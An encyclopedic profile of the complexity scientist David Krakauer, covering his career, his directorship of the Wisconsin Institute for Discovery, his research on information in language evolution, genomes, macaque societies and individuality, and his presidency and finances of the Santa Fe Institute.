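# David Krakauer: career, research and presidency of the Santa Fe Institute

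## Education and posts before the presidency

David Krakauer (born 1967) is an evolutionary theorist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), an independent research institute for complexity science in New Mexico. He is also the institute's William H. Miller professor of complex systems and, according to SFI Press' *David C. Krakauer*, editor in chief of its publishing house. Specialists know him for mathematical work on how living things acquire, store and use information, though most other readers know him from magazines and podcasts. His essays at Nautilus' *David C. Krakauer* include pieces on human stupidity, doubt, and what AI leaves for scientists to do. He discussed *The Complex World*, his introduction to his field, on The Transmitter's podcast *Brain Inspired* (2025).

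Evolutionary theory is the part of biology that explains, often mathematically, how populations change over generations as some inherited variants leave more copies than others. Complexity science is the search for common principles in systems of many interacting, often adapting parts, such as cells, brains, markets and societies. Researchers in the field disagree about what it covers, and Krakauer defines it more narrowly than many.

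### What Krakauer means by complexity

Krakauer explained how he defines complexity science in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 10*, a conversation with a former chairman of SFI's board. A field can be defined by its history, its methods, or its domain, meaning the part of the world it deals with. Many people define complexity science by its methods, such as network theory or computer simulations of many individual agents. Krakauer prefers to define it by its domain, which for him is networks of adaptive agents. An agent in this sense is anything that learns and forms some representation of its surroundings for its own ends, such as a neuron in a brain or a trader in an economy.

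Krakauer distinguishes complex systems from merely complicated ones. A clock and the solar system are merely complicated, because their parts don't adapt. His test is the length of the theory needed to describe the system. Einstein's equations of gravity stay the same length however much matter they cover. In a complex system, the parts keep learning and evolving, so the theory has to grow as the system grows.

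Krakauer says the test applies to the process that generates a behavior, which puts chaos on the complicated side. Three short equations can generate behavior that seems random. Chaos looks like a counterexample because a full description of that behavior gets longer the more of it there is, but a few lines describe the process. Sand piles, whose avalanches are a stock example in writing about complexity, are also on the complicated side. So are simple cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule and can produce very intricate patterns.

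The definition is clean, but it excludes several of the systems on which researchers in the field developed their methods. Krakauer more or less grants this when he calls the physics of sand piles an important part of the toolbox. The definition also fits somewhat awkwardly with his aim, stated in the same conversation, of arriving at very general theories. If a theory has to lengthen along with the thing it explains, it isn't obvious how general it can be. He concedes that nobody has worked out how the behavior of the parts produces the behavior of the whole in the brain or the economy, as physicists have for superconductivity. His hope rests on a claim he made when SFI chose him as president, that many of these systems share an underlying formal structure that mathematics and computation can reveal.

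### London, Oxford and Princeton

Krakauer was born in Hawaii, grew up in Portugal and England, and studied at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London. Biographies differ on what he studied there. SFI's announcement of his appointment as president lists degrees in biology and computer science, and Jim Rutt introduced him as having studied both as an undergraduate. A January 2013 profile in Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, lists a master's degree in computer science and mathematics. A biography from the public radio program To the Best of Our Knowledge lists the same master's and an earlier London degree in an unspecified subject. He probably took a first degree that included biology, then a master's in computer science and mathematics, but it is unclear whether he also studied computer science as an undergraduate.

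He moved to Oxford for his doctorate, which he completed in 1995 with a thesis titled "Cognitive ecology: a theoretical perspective". Cognitive ecology is the study of how an animal's ways of perceiving, learning and remembering suit its environment. The title already reflects his interest in minds as products of evolution, for which the public now knows him. His supervisors were Alasdair Houston, who builds mathematical models of animal decisions, and Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist known for statistical methods of comparing species.

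Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Professor David Krakauer* has the fullest dated list of his next posts. He stayed at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, and two years later became a Wellcome Research Fellow in mathematical biology and a lecturer at the university's Pembroke College. In 1999 he went to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, and while there was also visiting professor of evolution at Princeton University. The institute is separate from the university, but SFI's announcement places it "at Princeton University", and the radio program's biography also conflates the two.

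SFI hired him as a professor in 2002, and he became chair of its faculty in 2009. He has also held visiting fellowships at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Santa Barbara. At SFI he worked closely on how groups process information with his wife, Jessica Flack, who studies animal behavior and social evolution. SFI has no departments and gives no tenure. It also had no laboratories, because nearly everyone there was a theorist, and Krakauer thought this made it much easier for people from different fields to mix. He went next to Wisconsin, which had many laboratories.

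### The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery

The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery (WID) is a cross-disciplinary research center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It was the public half of a public-private venture, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Wiley to tackle interim role leading new institute* (2008). The private half was the Morgridge Institute for Research, which concentrated on biomedicine. Both moved into a new $210 million building, which opened in December 2010 and also housed a public space run by the university's alumni research foundation. The three together were called the Wisconsin Institutes for Discovery, a plural name that confused even the local press.

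Krakauer became director of the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery (WID) in November 2011. SFI's announcement calls him its "first permanent director", which fits the record. Marsha Mailick Seltzer had become interim director in August 2006, according to Devitt (2006), in *Marsha Mailick Seltzer, PhD, named interim director of Wisconsin Institute for Discovery*, and John Wiley, the university's outgoing chancellor, succeeded her in November 2008. Several biographies, including *David Krakauer* from Complexity Science Hub, a research center in Vienna, give Krakauer's title as "founding director", which isn't quite right. WID's *Leadership* page reserves "Founding Director" for Wiley and lists Krakauer among the past directors, with the dates 2011–2015.

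Krakauer left SFI because he wanted to know whether its way of working would work elsewhere. In an interview with Barncard (2011), in *David Krakauer nurtures scientific collaboration*, he compared SFI to a greenhouse where one starts a plant before moving it outdoors, in this case to Madison. Madison had scale, critical mass in dozens of fields and, unlike SFI, plenty of laboratory equipment. Krakauer and Flack called the approach "transcience". Most sciences divide the world by object, so that one department studies molecules and another studies computer chips. Transcience would instead group problems by similar structure and dynamics. He reasoned that if a cell responds to information much as a computer network does, the same insights should apply to research on both.

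He has held to this since. In a 2024 newspaper interview (available in translation from the University of Amsterdam, 2024), he said he starts with a concept such as information or energy and only then looks for cases of it in the world. He also said he dislikes the word "interdisciplinarity" because it suggests that scientists already have all the Lego bricks and need only stick them together.

At WID, Krakauer brought in people whom a research institute would not normally invite. Before he arrived, he told Barncard (2011), in *Krakauer chosen to lead Wisconsin Institute for Discovery*, that he wanted social scientists and humanists in the institute because one can't contribute much to society without the people who study it. By September 2012, WID had an external professor program for people outside the sciences, which WisBusiness' *UW-Madison* (2012) announced. The cartoonist Lynda Barry,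 two public radio presenters and a television travel editor came as visiting scholars. A "Humanities Hackathon" introduced artists and literary scholars to computational techniques.

He also wanted money and ideas to move between the university and business. At a lunch for local business people in early 2012, he argued that companies were cutting basic research and federal money for universities would not last, so the two sides needed each other (*An entrepreneurial wonderland*, In Business). WID would grow "hybrids", projects no department would own, and then send them back to the campus. By then he had begun to describe WID as a greenhouse, a more sheltered role than he had first given it. Within a year he was holding regular meetings with the heads of an insurer, a biotechnology firm and a construction company, and WID had opened a workspace for student entrepreneurs.

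At the same lunch he went further, telling the audience, "I think departments as we know them are over." He said the same of disciplines. He thought it madness for students to sit through lectures on calculus or thermodynamics when they could watch the best lecturers online. He proposed that the university "significantly reduce" its undergraduate numbers and take more graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whom he saw as the workhorses of basic research. He later retreated from that proposal and said the nature of undergraduate education had to change instead.

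The institute behind this talk was small. Its operating budget in 2012–13 was $1.4 million, not counting the grants its researchers won for themselves, and it had about 220 associates, with faculty drawn from departments across the university. Their work fell under eight themes:

- cell growth
- epigenetics (the chemical switches that turn genes on and off)
- systems biology
- computing tools for research
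- optimization
- video games for learning
- living environments, which included technology for health care at home
- the Center for Complexity and Collective Computation, which Krakauer and Flack ran together

The university chose the themes after an open call for proposals from its faculty, and Krakauer was already talking about WID's "theme leaders" in September 2011, before he had started work. Kierstead, a student journalist at the university, therefore seems too generous in crediting him with creating all eight. He certainly created the center he shared with Flack, and he developed the rest.

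### How the directorship went

Early reactions on campus were friendly but cautious. François Ortalo-Magné, dean of the business school, called the job "an assignment in cultural change". Mike Knetter, who ran the university's foundation, spoke of an immovable object meeting unstoppable outside forces. Krakauer told *Isthmus* that WID would fail if it copied the university around it, and that he fought pressure to conform every day.

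By the time he left, he was tired of fighting a culture he described, in a 2015 exit interview with Isthmus, as "really intolerant of taking risks". He said the trouble came from middle-ranking staff in offices such as human resources, grants and compliance, not from the faculty or the chancellor. In his account, these staff feared an audit and so refused requests without weighing them, which he put down to a system that gave them no authority to experiment. He expected to be "neutralized" by the safety of academic life if he stayed.

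None of those offices gave its side in the article, but Patricia Brennan, a professor of nursing and industrial engineering who led WID's living environments laboratory, gave another view of the same friction. "David became the kind of leader we needed," she said, and she credited him with pushing the institute in a way that nobody there could have managed alone. She also thought that he had stumbled as an administrator on a big, messy campus, and that he would sometimes "wail at our traditions", which some of her colleagues rather liked. Her account is the most useful on record, since she worked under him and had no evident reason to flatter or hurt him. A retired administrator, whom the newspaper did not name, said Krakauer had kept his distance from the Morgridge Institute next door, with which WID was supposed to collaborate, but Wiley said the two had worked together "pretty well".

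It's hard to tell from the published results how far the experiment succeeded. *Isthmus* reported that by 2015 WID had 403 professors, researchers, students and fellows, and that its researchers had received more than $61 million in grants. Those numbers are respectable, but many of these people had posts in other departments, and some of the money would presumably have come to Wisconsin anyway. Krakauer had also said he would not go by numbers like these. In 2011 he proposed to judge WID by the density of its networks of collaborators and by how fast ideas and techniques spread through them, but neither his exit interview nor the university's announcements include such measurements. His fondest memory was of WID's undergraduate fellows trying to crowdfund a light bulb powered by microbes. He said cheerfully that it couldn't work, but that the students did real genetic research along the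 way. Noland Lendved, WID's communications manager, thought the culture Krakauer had built there would last.

In those final months, Krakauer also disagreed with many of his colleagues about tenure, which Republican legislators in Wisconsin were attacking. Professors wanted to defend it, while he wanted to study and change it. He considered the system unfair to junior faculty, women and minorities, and compared the review process to hazing. He also thought that scientists like him, who raise grants and move between universities, hardly needed tenure, but he acknowledged that it matters much more in the humanities, where scholars take on controversial subjects that bring in little money.

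Krakauer announced his resignation in December 2014 and left at the end of June 2015. Christopher Bradfield, a professor of oncology, became interim director on July 1 (Devitt, 2015, *McArdle’s Bradfield named interim WID director*). The Center for Complexity and Collective Computation moved to Santa Fe with Krakauer and Flack, and Krakauer began work as SFI's president on August 1.

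## Research on information in evolution and in groups

Throughout his work on languages, genomes, monkeys and ant colonies, Krakauer has asked how living things acquire, store, protect and use information. In his research statement for the Santa Fe Institute, he calls his subject "problem-solving matter", in contrast to the lifeless matter of the rest of the universe. In each of four papers from 1999 to 2020, he and his co-authors asked how some kind of order lasts when mishearing, mutation, fighting or time keeps damaging it.

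### How mishearing could have led to words

During his years in Princeton, Krakauer worked on the origin of language with Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist. In *The evolution of language*, Nowak and Krakauer (1999) imagined a group without language that could make a few sounds and had things worth referring to. They used evolutionary game theory, which treats behaviors as strategies in a game where higher-scoring strategies leave more offspring.

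In this kind of model, each individual has two tables of probabilities. One gives the chance pᵢⱼ that a speaker who wants to refer to object i makes sound j. The other gives the chance qⱼᵢ that a listener who hears sound j takes it to mean object i. "Object" is a loose term here, which *Evolutionary Language Game*, a companion paper from the same year, extends to animals, plants, actions and events. A speaker gets an object across when the listener reads the sound as the speaker meant it, so the chance of success is p multiplied by the listener's q. Adding this up over all objects and sounds, and averaging over the two directions of a conversation, gives the payoff for two individuals with languages L and L′:

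F(L, L′) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ q′ⱼᵢ + p′ᵢⱼ qⱼᵢ)

Suppose there are five objects, each with its own signal, and nobody mishears anything. The listener always identifies the right object, so the score is 5. If two objects share a signal, the listener has to guess which one the speaker means. Always guessing the same object gets that one right every time and the other never, while guessing at random gets each right half the time. Either way, the pair contributes 1 instead of 2, and the score is 4. In general, a language for n objects scores n if each object has its own signal, and n − 1 if two of them share one.

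Nowak and Krakauer started their simulations with random tables. Everyone talked to everyone else, and those who scored well left more offspring with similar tables. In this way, a population could come to agree on what sounds mean without anyone planning it.

Mishearing limits how many sounds a group can usefully add, because each new sound falls among the old ones and makes them easier to confuse. In an invented example, a group has two very different sounds for two objects, and listeners hear each correctly 95% of the time, for a score of 1.9 (0.95 + 0.95). The group then adds a third sound between them, and listeners now hear each outer sound correctly 70% of the time and the middle one 40%. The group can refer to three objects, but its score has dropped to 1.8. Nowak and Krakauer called this ceiling the "error limit".

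They got around it by combining sounds instead of adding more. If the group strings its two original sounds into pairs, it has four words. Each is slightly riskier than a single sound, since the listener has to hear both parts correctly, but the score rises to about 3.6. With strings of five, there are 32 words and the score is nearly 25. The number of words doubles with each extra sound, which far outweighs the added risk. A group can also leave some strings unused, so that the words it keeps are harder to confuse. Human languages work in much the same way, building "dog" out of three sounds that mean nothing by themselves. Nowak and Krakauer extended the reasoning to simple grammar, which they thought had also evolved to reduce mistakes.

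However, evolution won't necessarily find the best language. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto–language*, worked out which languages in this game are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare variant can do better against them, and found that some of these are ambiguous. If everyone uses signal 1 for both lions and snakes, listeners always take it to mean lions, and everyone uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for water, the score is 2 when it could be 3. Using one of the water signals for snakes would be better, but a speaker who tried this alone would make listeners think of water, and a listener who tried it alone would misunderstand speakers who meant water, so the population can get stuck at a score of n − 1.

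The model also assumes that speaker and listener want the same thing. Krieger (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, let their interests diverge and found that less information reached the listener. Speakers came to use words for intense states to describe milder ones, as happens with exaggeration.

A 2014 critique, *Conceptual and empirical problems with game theoretic approaches to language evolution*, goes further, arguing that the probabilities in such models are arbitrary, that ambiguity is often useful, and that anyone able to play the game already has the mental machinery that a theory of language evolution is supposed to explain. The last objection seems right, though limited. Nowak and Krakauer assumed creatures that could already link sounds to concepts and string sounds together, so their model explains why that ability would be useful but not how it arose.

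It's also uncertain how much information early calls lost on the way to a listener. The 2021 study *Orangutan information broadcast via consonant-like and vowel-like calls breaches mathematical models* notes that researchers had virtually ignored this loss, even though the models depend on it, and reports that orangutan calls don't fit them.

### Hiding mutations or exposing them

Genomes face a similar problem, because parents pass on their genes with copying errors. A genome is redundant when a mutation makes little or no difference to the organism, for example because a second gene does the same job. In *Redundancy, antiredundancy, and the robustness of genomes* (2002), Krakauer and Plotkin pointed out that redundancy is less common in large populations with high mutation rates, some of which are hypersensitive to mutation. They called this hypersensitivity "antiredundancy". Many viruses,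 for instance, have overlapping genes, so one mutation can damage two proteins at once.

An example shows why a large population might be better off this way. Suppose one birth in a hundred brings a new harmful mutation, and carriers have half as many offspring as everyone else. Selection removes them quickly, so they settle at about 2% of the population, which loses half of 2%, or 1%, of its offspring on average. Now suppose a backup gene softens the damage, so carriers lose only 5% of their offspring. Selection removes them more slowly, so they build up to 20% of the population, and the average loss is 5% of 20%, which is again 1%.

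In the long run, the backup does not benefit the population. If maintaining it reduces fitness at all, as Krakauer and Plotkin assumed, lineages without it will do better. Exposing mutations also keeps most of the population close to the original, undamaged type.

In a small population, chance matters more and selection less. A harmful mutation can spread by luck until every member carries it, leaving no undamaged type for selection to favor. A backup that limits the harm to each individual is then worth maintaining. This prediction ran against the view that selection for robustness would be inefficient in small populations, which biologists often supposed, according to *Effects of population size and mutation rate* (Elena, Wilke and colleagues, 2007).

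The conclusion depends on redundancy having a disadvantage, and redundancy is hard to measure. Yeast can often lose one gene of a duplicated pair without obvious harm, which suggests that the other gene acts as a backup. Li, Yuan and Zhang report in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* (2010) that several studies had found little overlap in function between such pairs, but after examining about 500 pairs they concluded that duplicates do need overlapping functions to cover for each other. Since biologists can disagree about this even in yeast, comparing redundancy across species with very different population sizes will be harder still.

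### Policing among macaques

Krakauer's long collaboration with Jessica Flack has centered on what they call collective computation, the process by which a group of interacting individuals arrives at an outcome that no member works out alone. They have studied it in pigtailed macaques in several joint papers. A macaque acknowledges that another is more powerful by silently baring its teeth at it, and within any pair the same monkey always gives the display. Each monkey responds only to its own experience of the others, but together the displays work like a running vote on who has power. A few animals receive far more of them than the rest, and those few can break up other monkeys' fights without taking sides, which Flack and Krakauer call policing.

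*Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006), which Krakauer co-wrote with the primatologist Frans de Waal and others, reports an experiment on how policing affects the rest of a group of monkeys. The researchers removed the monkeys that did the policing, an approach they borrowed from genetics, where researchers "knock out" a gene to learn what it does. The group's 84 monkeys lived at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia. Over 20 weeks in 1998, the researchers removed three of the four adult males together for 10 hours at a time, on randomly chosen days every two weeks. Flack waited two hours for the group to settle down, then recorded every 15 minutes which monkeys were grooming, playing, sitting in contact or sitting within arm's reach of each other.

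Removing three sociable animals shrinks the other monkeys' networks even if their behavior doesn't change. To account for this, the researchers also deleted the three males from the records of ordinary days. Any difference between this virtual removal and the real one had to come from changes in how the remaining monkeys behaved.

| Network | Number of partners in the real removal, compared with the virtual one | p-value |
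|---|---|---|
| Grooming | Fewer | 0.009 |
| Play | Fewer | 0.027 |
| Contact-sitting | No clear change | 1.0 |
| Within arm's reach | More, but not quite significantly | 0.051 |

Without the police, the monkeys also tended to groom, play and sit with others that had about as many partners as they did. They could reach fewer others through a partner's partner, and the arm's-reach network became more cliquish. Flack and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the monkeys built smaller, less diverse and less integrated networks of all four kinds. That overstates the results, since the monkeys had fewer partners only in grooming and play. The finding is still interesting because, of the four activities studied, monkeys do most for each other in those two.

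*Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005), an earlier analysis of the removals, had found more aggression and less reconciliation when the three males were away. The researchers also checked other explanations. They found no sign of a struggle over rank, no other monkeys took over the policing, and removing a low-ranking female had no comparable effect. Flack told Scientific American, in *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*, that they left the dominant female in place, although she sometimes polices too, because removing her would have disrupted the whole group.

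These results come from one captive group and one set of males. Monkeys that live together aren't independent cases, so the p-values are evidence about that group and much weaker evidence about the species. The low-ranking female is also an imperfect control. Removing her shows that the group can cope with losing an ordinary member, but the three large males could matter for reasons other than policing.

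Studies of other primates suggest that the result may not apply widely. According to *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a 2011 study of rhesus macaques, policing depends on a very unequal distribution of power, so it may stabilize only societies that have one. In *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, Beisner and McCowan (2013) studied seven captive rhesus groups and proposed that monkeys who take sides can also keep the peace, for example by supporting unrelated subordinates. Chimpanzees rarely police. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* suggests that they usually manage conflict in pairs and need policing only in unstable times, such as when ranks change among the top animals.

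### What counts as an individual

In the macaque study, the individuals were obvious. Krakauer, Flack and three co-authors later asked how to identify individuals when they aren't. Biologists often rely on membranes, shared genes or the ability to replicate, but each criterion has exceptions. In many ant species, most workers never reproduce, and a colony can be spread over several separate places. A human body contains roughly 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) proposed that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. Ideally, they wrote, visitors to another planet could identify its individuals from measurements alone, with little idea of what kind of life to expect.

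To make this precise, they used mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. A reliable report of the result removes all of it, so the report and the toss share one bit, while a second, unrelated toss shares none with the first. In symbols, if S is a system's present state and S′ its next state, then

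I(S;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S)

where H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next state and H(S′|S) is the uncertainty that remains once S is known. A system that can only ever be in one state scores zero, because there is no uncertainty to remove.

The system also has an environment, E. Everything that the present reveals about the system's next state can be split in two:

I(S,E;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(E;S′|S)

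The part I(S;S′) is what the system's own state reveals, and I(E;S′|S) is what the environment adds to that. But one can equally well give the environment the credit first, which leads to a different split, I(E;S′) + I(S;S′|E). Krakauer and colleagues took three measures from the two splits:

- **Organismal individuality**, I(S;S′), is how well the system predicts its own future.
- **Colonial individuality**, I(S;S′|E), is how much the system's state adds once the environment is known.
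- **Environmental determination**, I(E;S′|S), is how much the environment adds once the system's state is known. It picks out driven systems, such as a vortex that a temperature difference creates in a fluid.

A switch and its environment, each either on or off, illustrate how the measures differ. In the first three cases below, the environment changes at random.

| What the switch does | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
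|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Flips whenever the environment is on | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copies an environment that stays the same | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, neither the switch nor the environment predicts anything alone, but together they predict the next state perfectly. In the fourth, the switch already matches its environment, so observing the environment doesn't improve the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues treat that kind of shared information as a sign of adaptation. They also tested two units that influence each other probabilistically. The organismal and colonial measures were hard to tell apart when each unit's influence was separate, but the measures diverged when the next state depended on the combination of system and environment.

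A mammal scores high on the organismal measure. It regulates its temperature, remembers things and inherits genes suited to its surroundings, so its present state reveals a lot about its future. In an ant colony, what a single worker does next depends heavily on other ants, which count as environment if the boundary is drawn around that worker. If the boundary is drawn around the colony, those influences become internal, and the colony's present state should predict its future much better than the worker's does. The colony can therefore count as an individual even though it doesn't replicate as a whole. Its ants can too, since the theory allows individuals inside individuals and treats individuality as a matter of degree.

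It is less clear which kind of individual an ant colony is, despite the label "colonial". The 2020 paper's example of the colonial kind is microbes, which depend on constant interaction with their surroundings. In an earlier preprint, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues expected a colony to show a large excess of I(S;S′) over I(S;S′|E). By 2020 they instead took a large excess as a sign of inherited information, which is typical of organisms, although the formulas hadn't changed. The later interpretation fits the formulas better, but the reversal shows how loosely the mathematics determines the names. Neither version includes measurements from real ants, which might settle the question.

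A bigger problem with finding boundaries is that the organismal and colonial measures never decrease when more of the world is counted as part of the individual. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged this and said that a precise boundary would require some penalty for size, but they left an algorithm for future work. Such an algorithm would have many possibilities to search, because n measured variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a million for 20 variables. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, argued that a good account should also consider how much measurement and computation are needed, which Krakauer and colleagues left out. On his view, treating a group of cells as one individual is justified when it reduces the work of prediction without making the predictions much worse.

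Bourrat also warned that, on his own account, separate cells swimming toward the same food can look like parts of one body. The organismal measure has the same weakness, as the fourth switch shows, and taking the environment into account helps with both. A clock is a harder case because its present state predicts its future extremely well, yet Krakauer counts clocks as merely complicated. The 2020 paper deals with such cases by also requiring robustness, meaning that the system corrects errors and keeps its internal state steady. That's reasonable, but it brings back some of the biological judgment that the measures were meant to replace.

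So far the theory's most substantial application has been to simulated life. In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) used a model in which each species' success depends on which others are present. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations at each of several mutation rates, and scored single species and groups of species on the organismal measure. They divided each score by the size of the group, which is one way to keep larger groups from winning automatically. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species outscored single species, and groups of five or six usually scored highest. At mutation rates of 0.042 and above, single species outscored groups, and beyond about 0.05 no stable populations remained. The model did not reward groups as such, so the results are a fairly strong demonstration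 that groups can emerge as units, at least in a simulation.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, developed a related theory for cellular automata that can also follow individuals as they split and merge. He started from the problem that exact copies can't be told apart by comparing their contents. His solution is to disturb one copy, which changes that copy's future but need not affect the other's. For one simple rule, he proved that a square pattern divides into four separate individuals. Krakauer and colleagues avoid the problem of copies by considering one candidate at a time, which isn't possible for long in a theory that has to track offspring.

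## Leading the Santa Fe Institute and editing its press

Krakauer became SFI's seventh president on August 1, 2015, after an 18-month search. He succeeded the archaeologist Jerry Sabloff, who had led the institute since 2009. Michael Mauboussin, who chaired the board of trustees, called the choice "not a casual nod bred by familiarity", presumably because Krakauer had worked at SFI for nine years before he went to Wisconsin.

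In the announcement, carried by Newswise, Krakauer said researchers had for too long studied economies, technologies and environments one at a time, or at most in pairs. He wanted SFI to study many such systems together and how they evolve in response to one another. He said SFI's method was to look at a phenomenon from different angles until someone saw it in a new way, then test the idea with data, math and computation. In the week he took over as president, perhaps thinking of his years with Wisconsin's compliance offices, he told The Santa Fe New Mexican that people rarely get "an opportunity to break the rules" (Santa Fe Institute, 2015).

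He also thought SFI had become too cautious. According to Wiederholt in *Embracing Complexity*, he divides its history into phases. In the fourth, the internet and big data let researchers test their theories against the real world. He wants the fifth to keep that rigor but bring back the risk-taking of the early years, because he thinks institutions grow complacent as they succeed. In his 2024 newspaper interview, which the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study translated, he said the founders had hoped for a grand unified theory of everything and that this was "totally unsuccessful". He was more interested in their utopian enthusiasm.

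### How the institute works

SFI has 10 resident faculty, 21 postdoctoral researchers and more than 100 external faculty, whose main jobs are elsewhere. About 1,000 people visit each year, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship*. Around 2018, SFI counted 12 resident professors, roughly 15 postdoctoral fellows and more than 800 visitors a year. Postdoctoral researchers stay for up to three years and pursue their own projects. Much of the collaboration happens in workshops and small working groups that bring visitors together around a question.

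SFI still has no departments or laboratories. Krakauer has long considered the lack of laboratories an advantage, but it wasn't entirely a choice. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute’s economic and geographical influence on the computational bent*, traced it partly to a shortage of money for facilities. SFI also had to settle in a residential area on the edge of town, where neighbors and local officials stopped it from building potentially noxious experimental facilities.

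SFI has no departments, so its president seems to shape it mainly by raising money, agreeing with donors on how it will be used, and bringing in people. In spring 2025 the trustees, who hire the president, renewed Krakauer's contract for five years and elected the investor Ian McKinnon as their chair, according to the Santa Fe Institute (2025). McKinnon said that with the contract settled, they could consider which new areas of science or geography to explore and which thinkers to invite. Krakauer was still president in November 2026, when he and his SFI colleague Christopher Kempes wrote *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) for Nautilus.

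### Money

SFI lives largely on gifts and grants, which made up 91% of its revenue in 2024. ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* collects the tax filings, from which these figures come, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22.2 | 11.6 | 34.3 |
| 2020 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 47.0 |
| 2021 | 57.8 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| 2022 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 83.1 |
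| 2023 | 9.2 | 16.7 | 49.6 |
| 2024 | 51.8 | 17.0 | 84.4 |

Spending was lower in 2020 than in the year Krakauer arrived, then rose by about 60% in four years. It rose by 46% over the whole period, but US consumer prices rose by about a third, so the real increase was about 10%. Krakauer was paid about $445,000 in 2024. Sabloff was paid about $240,000 in 2014, his last full year as president.

The jump in revenue in 2021 probably came from a pledge by Bill Miller, an investor and former chairman of SFI's board. He pledged $50 million that November for research programs and facilities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Salk Institute Lands $100 Million From Qualcomm Founder*. American nonprofits normally count a firm pledge as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the money takes years to arrive, so high revenue in a given year doesn't necessarily mean the nonprofit received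 much cash.

The later swings are harder to explain. In 2023, net assets fell by about $34 million, though SFI spent only $7.4 million more than it took in. They recovered in 2024, when SFI recorded $47 million in gifts and grants. These swings make the first and last rows weak evidence that Krakauer more than doubled SFI's wealth. The rise in spending, which came mostly after Miller's pledge, is better evidence of growth.

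### What Krakauer started and what he inherited

Krakauer started the InterPlanetary Festival, a free public event in Santa Fe's Railyard district that mixed panel discussions with concerts, films and art. SFI held the first in June 2018. The second, on June 14–16, 2019, drew more than 8,000 people, according to SFI Press, a large crowd for a city of under 90,000.

Krakauer initiated the InterPlanetary Festival, according to Newswise. He argued that one person's actions now affect the whole planet, but people still have habits from a time when they didn't. "Space is a laboratory for us to get things right," he said. Planning a settlement on another world forces people to think about energy, government and waste from the beginning, so the panels also covered cities and sustainability on Earth. SFI canceled its planned third festival, according to *SFI’s Third Annual InterPlanetary Festival*.

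Krakauer also helped design the Miller Omega Program, which funds people, projects and events with very uncertain outcomes, whose untested ideas could change the field if they prove correct. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *The Miller Omega Program*, Miller provided the money and settled the program's values in discussion with Krakauer. The program's listed resources include the festival, the press and a series of meetings on artificial and natural intelligence. Of everything SFI has started under Krakauer, this program comes closest to his stated aim of restoring risk.

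SFI's second campus is a 36-acre estate in the village of Tesuque that the collectors Eugene and Clare Thaw gave it in 2012 or 2013 (SFI's own accounts differ). Expanding into the estate was already a ["longtime goal"](#) when Miller gave $5 million in 2018, at least $3 million of it for the campus.

The Santa Fe Institute's *McKinnons give $3 million to expand science at SFI* describes the expansion in those words, so Krakauer was carrying out an existing plan.

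Krakauer indirectly helped fund the campus. In 2015 he and Miller organized a symposium on money and currency, which Miller says prompted him to buy Bitcoin at about $200. The $5 million came from that investment, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Bill Miller inaugurates namesake campus* (2019), and Miller jokingly calls the site "the campus Bitcoin built". The campus opened in November 2019.

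SFI's work with companies also predates Krakauer. Its Business Network, now called the Applied Complexity Network, gives companies and government agencies access to researchers and meetings. William Tracy first appears in the tax filings as vice president for strategic partnerships in 2016, and by 2026 the network had an academy on AI and complexity for industry leaders. Income from services of all kinds fell from about $1.5 million in 2015 to $1.2 million in 2024, but ProPublica doesn't separate company fees from the rest, so it's hard to tell whether this work has grown.

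McKinnon and his wife, Sonnet, gave SFI $2.5 million for education in 2015, while Sabloff was president, and $3 million for workshops and working groups around 2018, after long discussions with Krakauer. McKinnon said at the time that SFI had "exponentially expanded its reach and scope" under Krakauer. Judging by staff and visitor numbers, its expansion since then seems to have been steadier.

### Criticism

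The sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni has studied SFI more critically than most. His *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* draws a comparison with Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets use scattered knowledge better than planners can.

 

Li Vigni argues that a market-minded view of the economy became part of how SFI itself operates. Its founders conceived it as an agile organization in a competitive environment, and its fundraising tends to turn science into a commodity.

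The criticism has some merit. When Miller opened the campus, he told the audience how ideas from SFI had led him to buy shares in Dell, AOL and Google. But the criticism is mainly about a design that Krakauer inherited, and the Omega program funds work with no promised return.

A more serious worry is that SFI depends on so few people. McKinnon is both a major donor and the chair of the board that employs Krakauer. The vice-chair, Sam Peters, used to work for Miller. Krakauer described McKinnon and Peters as "not only friends but colleagues" when they took up their posts. The trustees' praise is therefore weak evidence of how well he has done, though these ties don't mean they were wrong to renew his contract.

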